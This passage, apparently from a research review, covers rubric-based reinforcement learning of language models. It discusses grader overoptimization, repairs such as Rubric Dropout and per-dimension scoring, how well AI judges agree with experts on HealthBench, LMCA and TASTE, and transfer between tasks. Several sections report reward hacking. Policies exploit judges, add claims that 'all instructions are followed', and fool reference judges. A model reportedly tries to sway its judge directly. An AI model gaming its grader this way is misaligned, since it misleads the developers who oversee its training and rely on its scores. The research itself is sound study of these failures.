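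The panel also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model. All three panel members preferred the original, so the result doesn't depend on a single member. But no people compared the answers, and different instructions might have produced a smaller difference.

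Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same effect with the same policy and medical rubrics but a different training judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, the trained model's answers beat the original's on only 10.6% of the medical test prompts and 22.1% of HealthBench questions. They argue that standard rubrics reward only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers. They report that the result reversed when they also rewarded precision, the share of an answer that is both necessary and correct. The problem therefore isn't specific to one training judge, but because their comparison used the same judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, it doesn't show how much those instructions contributed.

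In the original experiment, the effect was smaller on HealthBench, where the panel preferred the original model on only about 57% of the questions on which it had a clear preference. HealthBench's criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults. The smaller effect fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the policy had not trained on those criteria. A direct test would train the same policy on the same prompts and vary only the share of weight given to faults.

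A stronger training judge reduced the problem but didn't solve it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

These results cast doubt on many of the reported gains from rubric training. In the medical run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, but judges who didn't see the rubric tended to prefer the original model's answers on HealthBench. So a higher score on physician-written criteria doesn't show that physicians would prefer the new answers, though the experiment doesn't show that they would prefer the old ones either. The experiment used one training run per setting, and the team tested larger policies only for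 judge error. A more capable policy might cover more points without adding as many mistakes.

The incomplete rubrics don't clearly support the stall forecast. The panel could tell that the answers had got worse when it judged them without the rubric, so current judges can detect at least some of what these rubrics leave out. But developers can't just train on such overall judgments, since a policy can exploit those too. The widening forecast depends more on whether developers can get the missing information into the reward, and keep it reliable during training, than on whether judges apply existing rubrics more accurately.

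## How much training a grader withstands, and which repairs help

Training against the weak judge in the Scale AI experiment improved the medical policy for about 200 steps, then made its answers worse. Researchers have found the same rise and fall with many kinds of grader. A repair can raise the peak quality or slow the decline that follows. Raising the peak matters more for whether a task is trainable, because a developer who could stop exactly at the peak would avoid the decline.

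### Why quality rises and then falls

Early in training, better answers usually get higher scores, so they become common. Later, the highest scores increasingly go to answers the grader has misjudged, like those with nonexistent references in the earlier example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates two causes. The first is random error. Suppose a score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and the two vary equally. An unusually high score is then partly luck, so only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. Quality therefore improves more slowly than the score, but it doesn't fall.

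The second cause is that the grader's errors grow as the answers change. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the grader's training data, the grader learns to reward length. Eventually the policy writes answers longer than any in that data, and their scores keep rising even though the extra length makes them worse.

### The 2022 curves

Measuring the fall with human graders would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its scores as true quality and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the large model's scores for the policy's outputs.

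They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the grader picks one. Two formulas fitted the results:

```
best-of-n:               R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)
```

R is the gain in true quality over the starting policy. d is the distance from that policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable they have become. α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the grader's errors eat into the gain. Each method has its own α and β. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

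```
best-of-n:               d* = α / 2β          R* = α² / 4β
reinforcement learning:  d* = exp(α/β − 1)    R* = β · d*
```

The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 throughout, to show what happens when a better grader lowers β by a fifth.

| Method | β | KL divergence at the peak | Quality gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.16 | 9.8 (n ≈ 47,000) | 1.56 |
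| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

With reinforcement learning, the better grader allows much more training and raises the peak gain by about a third. Training against the worse grader to a divergence of 20.1 would give a gain of only 1.12, less than at 7.4.

In the experiments with reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as graders got larger, while α hardly changed. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. But they warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for policies that could.

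### What newer work finds for judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a similar experiment with language-model judges and creative writing. The stand-in for true quality was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs of stories. Its labels were used to train smaller judges, which were then used to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters.

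Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A judge's accuracy was a poorer guide to how good the policy would be. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the reference judge more often on a fixed test, but policies trained with judges that answered directly peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

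The size of the policy also mattered, with larger policies peaking sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a larger policy may reach that divergence in fewer steps. But a stopping point that suits one policy may not suit another.

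"Quality" here still means the reference judge's opinion. In one of the directly judged runs, 94% of the policy's highest-rated stories began with the same line, and few readers would consider that good writing.

Other evidence on judge size is mixed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that planted biases swayed larger judges less, which fits the fall in β. But in *EvoLM* (2026), where the rubrics changed along with the policy, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained a better policy than any of the larger judges, which had up to 32 billion. The margin was small. Its policy averaged 69.3% across benchmarks, while the others averaged 66.5% to 69.0%. One suggested reason is that larger judges tolerate vague criteria, so the rubric writer has less need to be precise.

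A reference score that never falls during training can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that when policies were trained by judges that scored answers directly, reference scores rose and then fell as usual, even when those judges had rubrics written by the reference judge. Policies trained by reasoning judges kept their high reference scores, but only by fooling the reference judge. One of these policies, with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard.

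### More data raises the ceiling slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should train, given the amount of data behind the grader. In their model, the best possible gain has an upper limit:

```
gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons the grader learned from, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the grader.

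Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. The team trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gain closely followed this pattern, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. They used the reward models to choose among finished answers rather than to train a policy. Their theoretical model assumes that the comparisons don't depend on which answers turn out to be good, so it doesn't cover a developer who collects new comparisons where the policy has started to exploit the reward model.

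### Stopping early and hiding criteria

Early stopping ends training when quality peaks, before it declines. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing drift from the starting model had much the same effect, but it did not raise the quality reached at a given distance from that model. Finding the peak is difficult and takes expert checks, a stronger judge or a warning signal such as the self-internalization gap.

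*Rubric Dropout*, published by researchers at Scale AI and several universities in August 2026, tests a repair for developers who train past the peak. At each step, the code leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward calculation. The same criteria apply to every answer in a group, so the scores remain comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

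Hiding criteria adds noise but doesn't change, on average, which answers training favours. The noise is greatest for an answer whose advantage depends on a single criterion and smallest for one that is better on many criteria. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of narrow tricks, though they haven't established that this is why the method works.

GPT-4o-mini judged policies of three sizes during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored their answers on outside benchmarks. The table compares runs that used the full rubric with runs that hid about half the criteria. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

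| Policy | Subject | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half hidden | Late, full rubric | Late, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

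Hiding criteria mostly slowed the decline. In science, the largest policy peaked near step 200 either way, then fell 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden and 21.5 with none hidden. The difference lasted when training was extended to two full passes through the data. In medicine, hiding 20% to 50% of the criteria helped, but hiding 60% led to a lower score late in training than using the full rubric did.

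Some of the smaller gains may be luck. A repeat of the 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden had a late score of 23.1, no better than the 23.2 from the full rubric. The 7-point gain in science for the largest policy is less likely to be luck, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, which raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

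### Making answers compete within each dimension

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted the rubric criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. During training, the total score kept rising while communication style stagnated and the score on criteria about conciseness fell. The policy gained points where the rubric had many criteria at the expense of quality where it had few.

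Their first repair calculates a separate advantage for each dimension, using the same formula as GRPO, then averages these with equal weight:

```
R_i = average over dimensions d of [ ( r_i,d − mean_d ) / std_d ]
```

r_i,d is answer i's score on dimension d, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group on that dimension. GRPO then turns R_i into the final advantage. For the burn rubric, suppose the three pieces of good advice form one dimension and avoiding ice forms another:

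| Answer | Good advice | Avoids ice | Advantage, one total | Advantage, by dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | +1.26 | +1.43 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | −0.98 | −0.66 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 | −0.98 | −1.17 |

C and D used to tie, but D now scores lower because it recommends ice. B, which also recommends ice, gets less credit for covering everything else.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and compared the method with Rubric Dropout. Each cell gives the peak score, then the late one:

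| Benchmark | Full rubric | Half hidden | By dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 70.8 / 67.4 | 72.7 / 69.5 | 74.3 / 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 80.0 / 79.6 | 81.8 / 81.4 | 83.5 / 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.9 / 40.7 | 47.5 / 45.0 | 55.6 / 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 55.2 / 53.8 | 57.4 / 55.3 | 56.8 / 55.7 |

Scoring by dimension raised the late score and also raised the peak on all four benchmarks. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is the most convincing because that benchmark is scored against an answer key. In medicine, where the rubrics were already better balanced, the method did about as well as hiding criteria. Rubric Dropout also raised the peaks in these tests, more clearly than in its original medical tests.

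Equal weights alone don't explain the gains. Averaging the raw dimension scores without first putting them on the same scale lowered the late Arena-Hard score to 64.8, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

### Recovering what the rubric leaves out

Balancing can't help with a quality that no criterion covers, so Xia and colleagues added a reward model trained on people's overall preferences between answers. Much of its score repeats what the rubric already rewards, so they used regression to predict the score from the rubric's dimensions and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If an answer scores higher than predicted, the difference may reflect a quality missing from the rubric, such as a clear explanation.

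On Arena-Hard, this method reached a peak of 81.2 and a late score of 79.6. Most of the improvement came from the second grader, the preference model, which alone reached a peak of 78.0 and a late score of 77.1, well above every method that used only the rubric. Simply adding its score to the rubric's gave 79.0 and 78.1. Arena-Hard tests overall preference, so it favours a grader trained on overall preferences.

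The leftover part of the score can contain the preference model's biases as well as real quality, and a longer training run might exploit those biases. The team tested the method only on chat because specialised preference models for medicine and science weren't readily available.

### Criteria against known tricks

Developers can also write a criterion against a specific trick. In the *AdvancedIF* experiments, researchers at Meta noticed that the model they were training added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They added two criteria to every rubric. One was against odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other was against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that the tricks returned when they removed these criteria, but they give examples instead of counts.

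The team also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement score from 0.515 to 0.728, and found the trained judge harder to fool. Together with the other changes, this raised the policy's score on the team's own benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1. The policy's score on IFEval, which uses code to grade responses, barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0, though the starting model had little room to improve there.

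Such criteria can raise the peak if a trick would otherwise have taken over early. But someone has to notice the trick first, and the judge has to apply the new wording. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), four rounds of rewriting a rubric did not make a judge more accurate. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact matches with the reference labels from 46.3% at the start to 51.9%, a difference of only three of the 54 test cases.

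### Several judges, or a new one

Combining judges helps most when their mistakes differ. Suppose three judges each wrongly credit 10% of criteria, and the reward counts only the criteria all three accept. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of criteria are wrongly credited. If half of each judge's errors are common to all three, at least 5% are, and the model will learn to exploit them during training. Earlier studies cited in *Rubric Dropout* found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

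Replacing the judge during training is potentially more powerful. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of length d into k equal stages, with a new grader for each, would add this much quality:

```
extra gain = β · d · ln k
```

In the earlier reinforcement-learning example with β = 0.5, replacing the grader halfway to the original peak would raise the gain at that peak from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that the new grader is as reliable on the current policy's answers as the first was on the starting policy's. Updating rubrics during training is meant to have the same effect.

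### How quickly a strong model learns a hidden judge

In June 2026, the research company Fulcrum tested how well AI agents can work out what a judge wants. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, gave each agent a judge of poetry with a hidden rubric. The agent wrote instructions for a smaller model, which wrote poems, and the judge scored them. Each score used up one label from a fixed budget. At the end, the researchers tested the agent's final instructions on new topics and put the result on a common scale:

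```
score = ( S − S_blind ) / ( S_visible − S_blind )
```

S is the judge's average score for the final poems, S_blind is the average with no guidance, and S_visible is the average when the instructions come with the rubric visible.

Scores rose smoothly with the number of labels. Anthropic's Fable 5 outscored the other agents with small label budgets, but it gained nothing from the largest budget, where it scored about the same as the older Opus 4.6. Agents generally left part of their budget unused, so these scores may not be the limit of what they could learn.

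In one run against the hardest of the five judges, Fable 5 used about 480 of its 1,000 budgeted labels. It tried several styles, looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, and tested those features one at a time. It closed 91% of the gap between writing blind and writing with the rubric.

Keeping a rubric secret therefore gives little protection against a capable model. An ordinary training run reveals far more scores than this experiment did, though the policy usually learns from them by trial and error rather than by forming hypotheses. The experiment doesn't measure reward hacking, because pleasing the judge was the whole task and nobody checked whether the poems were good. Fable may have gone further. In a post collected on Backlist, a researcher describes it trying to sway the judge directly, the behaviour that Gao and colleagues' formulas leave out.

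### Can repair keep pace with the policy?

Larger policies don't always decline faster. In the full-rubric science runs in *Rubric Dropout*, the gap between the peak and late scores was 15.9 points for the smallest policy, 21.6 for the middle one and 17.1 for the largest. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked sooner under reasoning judges, but did not find that their peaks were lower. Results in their experiments were better with larger policies and with larger judges, so a developer who can enlarge both has a good chance of continuing to improve results.

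The developer of the strongest model has no larger model to use as a judge, so each refresh of the grader needs information from another source. For medical advice or strategy, that may mean new expert judgments about faults that are harder to spot than the previous ones.

If every refresh fully restores the judge, each round of training can add as much quality as the one before, and the task stays trainable. If each round adds only 80% as much as the previous one, the total gain stays below five times the first round's gain. The tests of Rubric Dropout and of scoring by dimension used the same judge throughout, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

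## How closely model judges agree with experts

We can't tell how good a model judge is from how often it agrees with experts unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other. A judge that agrees with experts 70% of the time is about as good as an expert if experts agree with each other 71% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time.

### Medicine and professional work

Model judges agree most closely with experts when each verdict is narrow, such as whether an answer meets one criterion in a medical rubric. The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment agreed with human experts about as well as frontier models did. In a similar test that OpenAI ran when it released HealthBench in 2025, physicians marked whether answers met particular criteria, and GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.71 against their verdicts. A judge can't do well on that measure by always saying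 yes. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

Whole pieces of work are harder to compare. GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals in each field compare two finished versions without knowing who or what made them. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time. The grader therefore predicted a professional's choice nearly as well as a second professional did, though neither predicted it very well.

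### Arguments about questions with no answer key

A physician can look up the right dose of a drug. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, or how to govern AI systems that don't exist yet, so people have to rely on argument. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic combine three benchmarks of this kind of reasoning into a single score from 0 to 100:

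| Benchmark | Weight | What the model does | What counts as right | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts | Experts' ratings | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences on related questions | Answers that don't contradict each other, on 567 checks | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory | An answer key by one expert, validated by another | About 100 |

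ACCoRD might prompt one copy of a model for the probability of A, and another copy for the probability of A and B together. To be consistent, the second probability can't be higher than the first. DTBench covers situations where someone can predict the model's choice, or where the model deals with near-copies of itself. Neither benchmark measures agreement with experts about other people's work, and a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong. Of the three, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) matters most for grading.

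One LMCA text is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The experts gave that one between 0.95 and 1.

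These experts readily agreed on which critique worked, even though philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". LMCA depends on this difference between judging an argument and judging its conclusion.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the benchmark, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A judge that rates every argument too high by the same amount therefore doesn't get a lower score, just as it does no harm under GRPO. Even an ideal judge would score only 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

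The best model on 10 August 2026 was Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6 on the whole index, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues put the index's ceiling at about 91, the weighted average of the three ceilings in the table. Anthropic's Fable 5 already answers 98% of DTBench questions correctly, so most of the remaining gap is in the other two benchmarks. Opus 5's LMCA score must be at least 56, because with a lower score it could not reach 73.6 even with full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench.

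Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Extending the LMCA trend, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the benchmark will start to saturate around August 2027. LMCA scores would then no longer separate the best judges, which could happen well before judges stop making mistakes.

### How far models are from a second expert

The research paper behind LMCA, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, compares models with experts more directly, using an earlier version with 951 critiques. Emery Cooper had rated nearly all of them, and three colleagues had each rated some of the same ones. The error in this table is roughly the average gap between a rating and Cooper's first rating, on a scale from 0 to 1:

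| Second expert | Critiques rated by both | Expert's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, had errors 28% to 50% larger than a second expert's. When it ranked critiques of the same text, which is closer to what GRPO needs, its weighted error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

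As a further check, four to six experts rated 52 critiques independently, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them and revising their ratings. An expert's ratings were on average between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5's were 0.169 away. The comparison favours the experts a little, because each one's final ratings are part of the average. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion, and experts with opposite views on a critique's conclusion still agreed on how strong the critique was.

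Some of the improvement came without discussion. When Cooper rechecked her own ratings, their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts therefore comes from haste or misreading, and a benchmark built on quick ratings will have a lower ceiling than it needs to.

The dataset could overstate how well models judge. Cooper and colleagues warn that its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument. That shortcut would be useless in a training run, where one policy writes all the answers in a group. Cooper is also the main rater, so LMCA mostly measures agreement with one careful person and her close colleagues.

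### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal can contain no bad arguments and still not be worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE* to test whether models can tell which projects are worth doing. The benchmark consists of pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred.

The team started with 93 real proposals from a research fellowship at Anthropic. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Filtering left 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each.

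Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them each scored the proposals alone, taking about six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, spent about four more minutes per proposal discussing their disagreements, and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

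Because the two pairs never spoke to each other, Baig and colleagues could measure how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair:

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
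| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and confidence alone raised it only a little. Agreement was clearly better than chance only where a researcher was still confident after discussion. That figure is high, but it comes from just 18 pairs of proposals.

To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions, using the researchers' scores. It kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

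Human agreement on this final set is 77%. To measure it, the team randomly picked one researcher's score for each proposal from the other pair of researchers, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 pairs of proposals. Both figures come from pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference, and researchers would agree much less often on two proposals picked at random.

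Fable 5 scored highest among the models, at 60%. The others scored from about 41% upwards, and none was reliably better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The humans had an advantage because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model to improve with effort both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written explanations suggest they used the examples to guess which techniques particular researchers liked, which wouldn't help them judge a new kind of proposal.

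Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time.

### Proposals that answer the same question

Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But if it was right on 60% of all pairs, it must have been right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question.

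The researchers and the models were given the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models largely did not follow them. On pairs from the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so a judge that compares answers to different questions well but answers to the same question poorly would be of little use for training. However, 18 pairs are very few. A developer would also normally want answers to address the question, so some of this failure may come from TASTE's unusual instructions, and a judge might do better with a rubric suited to the task. Goel and colleagues gave their judges rubrics taken from published papers, and training with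 those judges produced research plans that experts preferred.

### What agreement can't show

The 77% for researchers is not the highest score a model could get on TASTE. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

```
A = q² + (1 − q)²        which gives        q = ( 1 + √(2A − 1) ) / 2
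```

A is how often the experts agree. A perfect judge agrees with an expert exactly when the expert is right, so its score is q:

| Agreement between experts | Score of an expert-level judge | Score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 77% | 87% |

If experts agree with each other 53% of the time, an expert scored against another expert's judgments looks barely better than chance, and even a perfect judge would seem mediocre. If they agree 77% of the time, a perfect judge would score ten points higher than an expert-level one, which is about the margin of error for one model on TASTE. The benchmark can show that a model is much worse than a researcher, but it would struggle to show that a model is better.

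The calculation also assumes that experts make their mistakes independently. If most researchers wrongly expect a technique to work, a judge that shares their mistake will score higher than one that gets it right. Adding more pairs would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't remove this bias. Agreement with experts can't show that a judge is better than they are, because they would mark its verdict as an error whenever it was right and they were wrong.

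The recorded discussions show that about 37% of the researchers' disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about the prompt's role or not knowing about earlier research. More time and clearer instructions could reduce all of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different ways of weighing importance, novelty and feasibility.

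Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about what to expect. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research taste by experimental results, and the best model beats the expert baseline on that measure. But experiments can't determine how much weight to give novelty relative to feasibility. Such questions may have no right answer, and a developer has to choose whose preferences to train on.

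### Why the index and TASTE point in different directions

Opus 5 leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index but scores near chance on TASTE, where Fable 5 leads. The order of the models on TASTE may be luck, but the difference between steady progress on the index and almost none on TASTE needs an explanation.

A judge can see what is wrong with the critique about Aunt Dahlia from the text alone, but the value of a research project depends on how its experiments turn out and what other researchers do with the results. A model could therefore become excellent at finding flaws in arguments without getting much better at choosing projects, just as the ability to grade proofs isn't enough to tell which theorems are worth proving.

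LMCA's answers also vary more than TASTE's. Its critiques come from books, coursework, blogs, the researchers and several models, and range from worthless to decisive. Opus 4.6 wrote all of TASTE's proposals and graded the drafts in several rounds, and only the best were kept. This probably removed many of the differences that a model can see, so the judges had to choose between proposals that already looked good to a model. A low score on TASTE therefore doesn't mean that models can't tell a good proposal from a terrible one.

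The datasets also differ in size, with 1,461 rated arguments in LMCA and 92 pairs in TASTE, many of which share a proposal. LMCA compares models with experts who follow a detailed rubric and recheck many of their ratings, while TASTE compares them with a researcher's preferences. The human benchmarks aren't equivalent either, because 91 is an estimate of the best possible score on the index, while 77% is another researcher's score.

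Nobody has separated these causes. A study could do so by having the same experts rate both the individual arguments in a set of proposals and the proposals as a whole, then testing the same judges on both. For now, the index is fairly good evidence that judges are getting better at checking whether an argument works, which supports the widening forecast for tasks where that is most of the difficulty. TASTE gives some support to the stall forecast for choosing between plausible plans, although a larger benchmark could easily give a different result.

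### Answers optimised against the judge

HealthBench, GDPval, LMCA and TASTE measure agreement on fixed sets of answers. A model being trained against a judge keeps producing new answers, including more of the kinds the judge overrates.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs show how little a fixed test can reveal about how well a judge will work in training. The two judges' agreement with human experts differed by only four points, so a developer might reasonably have chosen the cheaper one. But the policy trained with that judge began to get worse on HealthBench partway through, while the one trained with the strong judge held its gains.

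Some of the critiques in LMCA were selected in a way that comes closer to the conditions of training. Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques and had their best judges rate them all. They then added to LMCA critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. Picking highly rated critiques is a single round of selection against those judges, whereas TASTE's proposals went through several rounds with Opus 4.6 as the grader.

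Neither benchmark can replace a training run, because selection only picks from what a model already writes, while reinforcement learning changes what it writes over hundreds of steps. LMCA also mixes the selected critiques with ordinary ones, so a single correlation can't show whether judges do worse on the selected ones. The judges used for the selection date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges will have different weaknesses.

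LMCA's design allows a more direct test. LMCA already has one model write a new argument against a text and a second model grade it, using the rubric and the experts' ratings of other arguments against the same text. It describes the resulting grades as fairly accurate. A developer could train the first model on those grades and, every hundred steps, have experts rate a fresh sample of its arguments without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's correlation with the experts started near 85 and stayed there, that would be much stronger evidence that better graders can widen the range of trainable tasks than the same score on the existing arguments. If the correlation fell while the grades kept rising, the judge would not be reliable for training, however well it had done on the benchmark.

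## Whether skill carries over to tasks that lack a grader

Training a model on some tasks can make it better at others that nobody can grade, an effect researchers call transfer. Helen Toner argued in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that near-term progress depends largely on where else developers can grade answers automatically and how far gains in those areas carry over to others.

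The more skill transfers from tasks with good graders, the less a weak grader matters to developers. Transfer could also help make a task trainable by improving the AI judges that grade it, since developers build those judges from the same models they train.

Comparing one generation of models with the next can't show that skill carries over, because developers train their leading models on many things at once. If a new model is better at both proofs and medical advice, its developer may have trained it on both.

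### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies a model's training prompts and its grader separately, keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. The prompts range from mathematics problems to open-ended chat, and the grader is either a verifier that checks answers or a reward model.

Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on the type of reward or the training prompts. Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as ordinary RLVR on mathematics did. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended. With a verifier, they levelled off whatever the prompts were.

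Transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended ones therefore seems limited, at least in this setting. Chat training improved mathematics more than one would expect, since a reward model for chat isn't designed to check algebra. The models could probably already do much of the mathematics, and almost any sensible reward brought it out. If so, the experiment is better evidence about drawing out existing skills than about learning new ones.

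The researchers used small models that answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so skills from a long training run like R1-Zero's might transfer more. They also used models as judges, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

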